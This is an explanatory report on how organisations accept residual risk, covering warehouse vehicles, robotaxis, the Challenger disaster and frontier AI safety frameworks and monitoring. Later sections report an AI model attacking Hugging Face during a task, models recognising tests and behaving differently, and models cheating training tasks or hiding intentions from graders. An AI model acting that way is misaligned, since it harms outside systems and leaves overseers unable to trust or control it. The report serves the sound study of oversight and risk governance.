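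The arrangement also depends on the likelihood grade, which for a learned component may depend on little more than the unit chosen. In the earlier example, the program executive officer would decide if collisions were counted per encounter, but the acquisition executive would decide if they were counted over a vehicle's life. The rule for unfinished work is harder to manipulate, because skipping a task for software with an index of 1 always sends the decision to the highest authority.

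### Limits set by someone else

In civil practice, the limit on tolerable risk is supposed to come from outside the project, and Guide 51 ties it to the values of society. Braun and colleagues observe that in a purely military context, by contrast, performance is key and the procuring authority can accept certain residual risks. They add that what is tolerable depends on whether a country is at peace or at war. The two systems differ less than their definitions suggest, because a company official still has to decide that a civil product meets the limit.

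Nuclear power has some of the clearest risk limits set by an outside regulator. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. A reactor's designers must also show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to bear the same burden of proof, with regulators setting the thresholds.

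When nobody knows a detector's miss rate, that rule keeps the vehicles parked, whereas a rule requiring a regulator to show that the detector was unsafe would let the vehicles operate.

American car regulation is closer to the second arrangement. According to the National Academies, the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end of a car's. Koopman and Widen write that the car industry in practice presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and treats any safety defect found later as the result of faulty development or manufacturing. So the manufacturer accepts the risk first, and the regulator may disagree after people have been hurt.

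The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before a system goes into broad use. This is reasonable, but a regulator that adopted the requirement would have to specify what evidence it would accept besides a failure count. Otherwise, it would be banning some systems without saying so.

Some standards let the company set the limit on acceptable risk. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable under the safety case, which the manufacturer writes. Koopman and Widen point out that this gives the manufacturer some freedom to decide what "safe" means. A reviewer should therefore examine the chosen limit before the evidence that the vehicle meets it.

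### The European test for residual risk

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal test for residual risk. Article 9 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, either because of their use, such as screening job applicants, or because they perform a safety function in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This duty covers both the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

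The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be judged acceptable. The overall judgement is needed because fifty hazards could each just meet a limit and still add up to too much risk. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who decides. In practice the provider judges first, and for most of the listed uses it also checks its own compliance with the Act.

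Article 9 constrains that judgement in two ways. First, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, then give users information and, where appropriate, training. This is close to Guide 51's order of measures, but "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so read literally it is stricter than ALARP, which lets an employer refuse a grossly disproportionate expense. Second, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand, so it can't choose a threshold to fit the miss rate it finds.

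An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, providers do not have to comply with Article 9, so there is no enforcement record to show how strictly authorities will interpret "acceptable".

### When other people bear the risk

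Braun and colleagues warn that the people affected by a defence system may not be those who decide about it. Their example is a missile battery that protects government buildings or other infrastructure in a populated area. Even if the battery works perfectly, debris from an intercepted target falls to the ground and may hit residents, who didn't buy the battery or formally accept its risk.

The residents may still be safer with the battery than without it. Showing this requires comparing the danger from debris with the danger from an undefended attack. Braun and colleagues consider the danger from an undefended attack extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what an enemy will do. The person accepting the risk on the residents' behalf is therefore uncertain about the benefit as well as the harm.

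Robotaxis raise the same problem in peacetime, because they can endanger pedestrians and firefighters who, unlike passengers, did not choose the ride. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 San Francisco incidents in which robotaxis interfered with fire crews happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the figure doesn't prove that the companies treated it worse. But the companies kept testing there, even though the number of calls was a good reason to test elsewhere first.

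The military's user representative is a partial remedy, because that person represents the system's future operators but not its neighbours. The National Academies propose a broader remedy, modelled on the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects in the United States. Researchers usually have to submit their plan to a board before an experiment, and the board reviews it again as the experiment changes. A similar board could review a plan to deploy machine learning in a safety-critical system.

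Medical researchers also normally ask each participant for consent, which a robotaxi company can't do with every pedestrian. A board would have to decide for them, so it should include someone with no stake in the company. In the warehouse, a technician and a visiting driver could review the operations director's record before it takes effect. They would know how often people climb a ladder beside the lane, which the director may not know.

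### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can support a decision to accept a risk when nobody can prove a failure rate. For the fenced warehouse, the claim might be that vehicles will injure at most 0.01 people a year at the remaining crossings. The argument is that few people cross, that the scanner stops the vehicle for nearly all of them, and that the detector can't interfere with the scanner. The evidence is the camera counts, the trial log and the wiring diagrams.

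The case should also include counter-evidence. Suppose a technician once found dust covering the scanner's window, and the self-check had not reported it. The writers could show that a new self-check detects such dust, or make a weaker claim. If they leave the incident out, the director will be accepting the risk based on an estimate that someone already had reason to revise.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. A team using the method builds the case alongside the component, in six stages. The main example is a stop-sign detector for a driverless car.

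| Stage | What the team has to justify | Stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | What the component must do for the vehicle to be safe | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | That a measurable target for the model captures this need | Score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove signs from German pictures that don't appear on British roads |
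| 4. Learning | The choice of model and the way of training it | Pick the model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers didn't use | Add pictures of partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | That it still works in the real vehicle, and keeps working | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

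The method makes each link between the vehicle's safety and the model's score explicit, so a reviewer can question it. For example, if the team pools all its frames to test the stop-sign requirement, a detector could meet the 95% target by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the other one. The car would drive past one stop sign in 20. To rule this out, the team would have to apply the target to each sign separately. A reviewer could raise this problem in stage 1, before the team collects any data.

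The accuracy measure in stage 2 also combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones in a single number, so a model could reach 0.90 while missing too many signs, if it did well on the other two. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies each of the original safety requirements.

In Stage 5, a separate team collects the verification data with an adversarial mindset, including more hard cases than the car would normally meet. In an illustrative result, the score falls below 0.90 when the fog exceeds 0.5 on the test's scale. The team can then argue that the model is good enough if normal operation never brings thicker fog. It is easier to establish how thick the fog gets than how the network will behave in it, but the car must then recognise thick fog and stop driving in it.

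Other groups have applied the method to a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian emergency brake and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that teams can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify the data requirements, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. They designed the method mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use. A separate safety case has to cover the rest of the vehicle.

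### Meeting a limit and doing enough

Engineers working on driverless forklifts have proposed splitting the case into two main claims. Forklift drivers adjust to people by watching their movements, eye contact and hand signals. A driverless vehicle that did the same would need a learned component to detect whether a person is giving way. If the component detects a signal that the person never gave, the vehicle may drive into them.

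The first claim is that the rate of such false detections is below a fixed limit, at a stated level of confidence. The limit could come from a comparison with human drivers. The second claim is that the developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Neither claim is enough alone. A sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can reasonably build, but a car that relied on it would still regularly fail to give way. Conversely, a product may meet its limit even though its developers skipped a cheap improvement.

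The claims also need different evidence. Final tests on unused data can support the first claim but not the second, because they are meant to measure the component, not improve it. The developers' choices during training support only the second claim. For example, the developers might show that they searched for better training settings until further searching brought hardly any improvement.

Splitting the case makes gaps in the evidence harder to hide. Developers often have plenty of evidence of careful work but little about the failure rate, and a single claim that the system is "safe" can obscure this. Splitting the case doesn't make the missing evidence easier to get. If the warehouse operator wanted 99.99% confidence that the detector misses at most one person in 50,000, it would need about 460,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 46 years, compared with 15 years for 95% confidence.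 An honest operator would state in the case that the claim is unproven and ask the director to decide on that basis, or would rely on the scanner instead.

### The charge of confirmation bias

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away contrary evidence. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

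The usual example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe, since it had flown for decades.

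Defenders of safety cases reply that a checklist can become paperwork too, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases". Rushby and the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield recommend searching for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or an argument might fail. The team records each defeater and its answer to it.

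The reply works only if someone is rewarded for finding defeaters. If the vehicle's developers write both the case and the objections, they will probably choose objections they can answer. An independent reviewer with enough time and technical knowledge is a better safeguard, but an expensive one. Judging an unfamiliar argument takes more expertise than checking off a list of required tests, and the reviewer can't defend a bad decision by saying they followed the list. There is little measured evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, or that the alternatives do better, so people on both sides argue mostly from individual disasters.

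### Accepting a risk for a limited time

A decision-maker who isn't convinced by the case can accept a smaller risk first. The warehouse director might allow one vehicle in ten to run for three months, with an attendant on board, before deciding about the rest. If the scanner turns out to be much worse than the trials suggested, those vehicles will do a tenth of the damage the full fleet would have done.

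The trial would provide almost no direct evidence about the collision rate, because one vehicle on the fenced floor meets about ten people a year. The trial could still expose a mistaken assumption, for instance if staff start propping a gate open because it slows them down.

Monitoring should therefore cover the assumptions as well as the accidents. The record assumes 100 crossings a year, or about eight a month. Suppose the director requires the vehicles to stop if a camera counts 16 or more in a month. If the assumed rate is right, the count would reach 16 by chance about once in seven years. If crossings had doubled, it would reach 16 in about 60% of months, so the operator would probably find out within two months. It could take decades for an injury to reveal the same change.

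The director should set the trigger before the vehicles start, because a manager with orders to fill may find reasons to treat 16 as a small number. The record should also name who can restart the vehicles, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the orders.

The vehicle itself has to enforce some limits. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle must refuse to start outside its operational design domain, and must respond safely if a sudden change forces it outside during a journey. Stopping may not be enough, because a stationary vehicle can block a fire exit and a shared fault can stop many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis stranded after a concert elsewhere reportedly overloaded the mobile phone network.

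Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring the component from monitoring the organisation and environment around it. The second kind can show that the original list of hazards was incomplete. While an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use, a new hazard emerged in which the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This would have counted as a success in an accuracy score for the diagnosis, but the team had to revisit the hazard analysis.

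Without an expiry date, a system can keep running without anyone deciding that it should. After 12 months, the director has to sign again or stop the vehicles. Retraining should end an acceptance early. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update, and the National Academies note that rules in most safety-critical sectors already require manufacturers to manage changes, retest and recertify. The new decision is quickest if the safety case doesn't rely on the detector to reduce risk.

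### What the robotaxi record shows

California accepts the risk of driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public deployment. It can also suspend these permits, as it did with Cruise's. Waymo has since built a driverless record long enough to compare with human driving.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

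| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less common than with human drivers, and those involving cyclists were 82% less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The interval for serious injuries is wide because few occurred. Even its lower end would be a large improvement, but it is less than half the headline figure.

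The result depends on the human baseline. The researchers used police-reported crashes in the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted for unreported injuries and for where in each city Waymo drives most. These choices make the comparison much fairer than a national average would. The baseline still includes drunk drivers and old cars. That suits the question of whether the streets are safer when a Waymo replaces a typical car, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The researchers' employer has an interest in the result, but American regulators collect and publish reports of robotaxi crashes, so outsiders can check part of it.

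The study can't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the average American death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as deadly would have a 54% chance of causing none, so testing the death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a rare fault that usually kills could go unnoticed in the injury figures. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so the results describe a series of versions rather than the one on the road today.

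Cars with a good average crash rate can still have a specific defect. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while children are getting on or off. Crash comparisons also leave out the delays that robotaxis cause for fire crews. Koopman and Widen add that mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars, so robotaxis that draw passengers from buses could increase deaths even if they were as safe as human drivers.

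The evidence supports letting Waymo continue operating on city streets like those in the study. A regulator deciding about motorways or snow would need new evidence, since the study covers neither.

### Acceptance by habit

Organisations can also accept a risk without deciding to. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known about problems with the joint for years.

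The space shuttle's design allowed no damage to the O-rings, but engineers found erosion after the second flight in 1981 and again after later ones. The shuttle returned safely each time, and managers gradually came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. When gas eroded one ring a third of the way through, they reasoned that the ring could have survived three times as much erosion and treated this as a margin of safety.

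Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected this reasoning. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody understood the joint. He wrote that a danger not having led to catastrophe before was "no guarantee that it will not the next time, unless it is completely understood" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues).

The successful flights were weak evidence of safety, even by simple counting. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's twenty-fifth, and twenty-four flights without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of disaster per flight, or roughly one in nine. Feynman found that NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100.

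The flight record also contained a warning. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it because of the cold. The discussion of earlier flights concentrated on those with damaged rings. These had launched in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission included the flights with undamaged rings as well, and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty in warmer weather. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F.

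Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' advice against launching after NASA objected to it. The engineers later testified that they had felt pressed to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. Their lack of conclusive data therefore counted in favour of launching.

In 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the O-rings. It barred launches until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. A manager waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. The senior officials who approved that launch didn't know about the waivers, or that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

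## How the scheme is applied to general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models also set launch constraints for themselves. Before testing a model, a developer names an ability that would make it dangerous, such as helping an untrained person build a biological weapon. If tests show that the model has that ability, the developer has to add safeguards or stop. Developers use this rule because the usual method, comparing an estimated risk with an acceptable one, is even harder to apply to these models than to the warehouse detector.

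### A model without a single use

The detector does one job in one building, but a general-purpose model may draft a wedding speech for one customer and hospital software for the next. Its developer never sees most of the places where it is used. What the model can do also depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software surrounds it. Guide 51 starts from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating the misuse of these models are still immature. Most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

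Some of the hazards come from people who want to cause harm. Nobody can count the people who would try to make a weapon with a model's help in the way that the warehouse operator could count crossings with a camera. Other hazards come from the model's own unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. A list of harmful requests from users would not have included this attack.

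There is also little accident history. Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022. Even if none has helped cause an epidemic, four years without a case show only that, with 95% confidence, the rate is below about three such events every four years. The models have also changed a great deal in that time.

Tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in 2024 and found that some had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026).

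A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this can bias a result in either direction, because the model may do what it thinks the tester wants. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

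### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add particular safeguards or halt. Like the American military's levels of rigor for software, it can be applied without a failure rate.

A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for models that reach this threshold include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), restricted access for vetted users, and security controls to protect the model's weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers.

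Some rules use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend this kind of threshold only as a first filter. Training computation is easy to measure, even before training ends, but is a very imperfect guide to what the model can do.

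A capability threshold does not measure risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs behind strong safeguards and the other is free to download. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people would misuse the capability. A developer therefore needs some other reason for choosing a particular threshold.

### Using a risk limit to set the threshold

Koessler and colleagues would base that reason on a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They recommend that companies define such limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

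To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 0.2%. If society will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the model may add at most 0.001 / 200, or five in a million, to each person's chance of success, which is half the original chance. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to make an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Testers could look for a similar improvement in novices' performance on harmless laboratory tasks of the same difficulty.

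This example also shows the method's weakness, because nobody knows how many people would try. If 20 people would, the model could make each of them six times as likely to succeed before reaching the limit, but with 2,000 it could improve their chances by only 5%. This one unknown input can therefore move the threshold from a barely detectable amount of help to a very large one.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A risk threshold keeps a company from choosing its limit after seeing the estimate. It can also help the company divide its safety budget consistently between hazards, and it lets the company change its safeguards as better ones appear. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the threshold.

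This seems a sensible use of a weak estimate, because outsiders can challenge the figure of 200 attackers, whereas a company that only declares its threshold appropriate gives them nothing to challenge. The calculation can't show that a model is safe, and a company would be misusing it by presenting the result as a measured risk.

### Attempts to quantify the risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each model divides an attack into steps and takes four main inputs: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. Experts estimated how each input would change if an AI model reached a certain score on two public tests of hacking skill. The researchers also had language models act as experts. They then ran a simulation that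 drew random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. The results suggested that attacks would be faster, more effective and aimed at more targets, though the main cause of the increase varied by type of attack.

In a 2025 survey on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the yearly chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

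| Situation | Median specialist's estimate of the yearly chance |
| --- | --- |
| Without the AI ability in question | 0.3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

At face value, the AI ability adds 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If HSE's limit for a major industrial site is extended along the less steep of the two lines described earlier, it would allow an accident with 100,000 deaths about once in ten million years. The increase alone is about 120,000 times that frequency. HSE never meant its criterion to cover epidemics, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap this wide.

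The specialists' figures are opinions about an event with almost no record, so nobody can check them the way they could check a count of missed pedestrians. One survey question did have a checkable answer. Most specialists expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a test found that a model had already done so by April 2025. Their view of the technology was out of date, which is a reason to trust their other numbers less, though it doesn't show whether those numbers are too high or too low. Comparing the rows is probably more useful than reading any row alone. The comparison suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk, and that much of this reduction may come from screening DNA orders, which no AI developer controls.

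### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk and follows the order of the classic loop:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and then look for other risks specific to its model.
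2. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, describes how each harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. A word such as "moderate" is an acceptable estimate.
3. **Define risk tiers.** The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. They may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier has to lie above the level the model has reached, so that there is always a next line to watch.
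4. **Determine whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the model with the tiers, adds a safety margin, and judges each risk and then all of them together.
5. **Proceed, or don't.** If the risks are acceptable, development, release and use may continue. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the developer must first take measures to make them acceptable. These may include more safeguards, a restricted release, or withdrawing the model. It then repeats the assessment.

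The safety margin has to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a tier at 50% on a virology test, and its model scores 42%. If better prompting raised the scores of earlier models by up to 12 points after release, a 12-point margin would put the new model at 54%, and the developer would have to treat it as dangerous even though it had not reached 50% in any test.

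Like Article 9 for high-risk systems, the Code leaves the level of acceptable risk to the developer, who must justify it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can question that justification, but two companies could choose very different tiers and both comply. Requiring a margin is also easier than deciding how large it should be. The twelve-point margin was based on earlier models, and a new prompting method might add thirty points.

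OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European rules and a similar Californian law. It covers the company's released models, but covers internal use only in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. This restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack came from a model under internal testing.

### Three developers' limits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published frameworks before the Code existed. The table compares the versions from Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to revise its framework.

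| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the limit? | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Beyond each, the industry should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and models that might undermine human control |
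| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| What if the evidence is inconclusive? | The sabotage threshold applies as soon as such harm is plausible. Other cases depend on judgement | It has applied High or Critical precautions before confirming the level | Alert thresholds sit below the critical levels, to give time to respond |

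OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. A company therefore needs safeguards for a Critical model even if it plans to use the model only internally.

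None of the three companies states how many deaths, or what chance of a catastrophe, it would accept. Google DeepMind comes closest, since several of its misuse levels refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale, but it doesn't put a number on "severe". In each company, the people who decide whether to accept a risk are also responsible for the company's commercial success. In American defence, an official outside the program decides whether to accept a High risk. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the board, which usually reviews the decision after the executives have made it.

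### When tests can't rule a danger out

The older frameworks relied on tests to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that three developers' policies called for evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, and set conditions for halting if mitigations fell short. In practice, results have often been close to the threshold. Developers have responded with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold because nobody can show that it hasn't.

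In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter weapons safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short news item, reports that by December OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

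In August 2026, OpenAI applied the precaution to training as well as release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After this and the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.) OpenAI also expects staff to pause a training activity if an alarm indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

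Precautionary classification works like the medical rule that assumes the software will fail. It prevents a company from treating a lack of evidence as reassurance, but it shares that rule's drawback. Once every new model counts as High, the label no longer distinguishes slightly worrying models from very worrying ones. The method also depends on having safeguards ready for the higher level. Anthropic already had its weapons classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4, so the precaution used some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests. Where nobody knows which safeguards would be enough, the only cautious option is to stop, which is a much greater sacrifice.

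### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause when such measures are missing. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

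Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the most careful company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

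According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing mitigations. It added a roadmap, which sets public goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Its one remaining conditional promise is to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

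In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a company can always convince itself with a safety case if the release matters enough to it. The old levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least to make it admit when it broke its word. thezvi also complains that the policy has no gate before deployment. Version 3.4 does require the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant releases, but it names no test result that would oblige the officer to refuse. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for it.

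Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates such an argument by breaking the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals into numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training process itself and tests of the finished model. Two of these are only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share a flaw, as with the warehouse's two sensors. If models can recognise tests, the experience with earlier models and the tests of the new one might both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed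 that the risk was low.

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the promise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and that the company said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay suggests that a company can wait without a binding promise. But outsiders can't tell from it when Anthropic would wait again, which the old promise was at least meant to specify.

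### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI moved towards more formal documentation after its incidents of summer 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

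A safety case for training has to cover a system that changes while the engineers are assessing it. The warehouse team could at least freeze the detector and test it. A model in training may learn to break out of its test environment after the team has signed the document, so much of the case has to concern the surroundings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed measures:

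- Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes, so that the model doesn't earn a high score by cheating.
- Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning. If they scored it, the model could learn to hide its intentions there, and monitors would lose a useful source of evidence.
- Developers track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level at which they block further progress.
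- The system stores records of what the model did where nobody, including the model, can alter them.
- A monitor alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* filled part of this gap by dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. When employees start using a model, it may get access to the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on live monitoring. Public release adds the risk that strangers will misuse the model.

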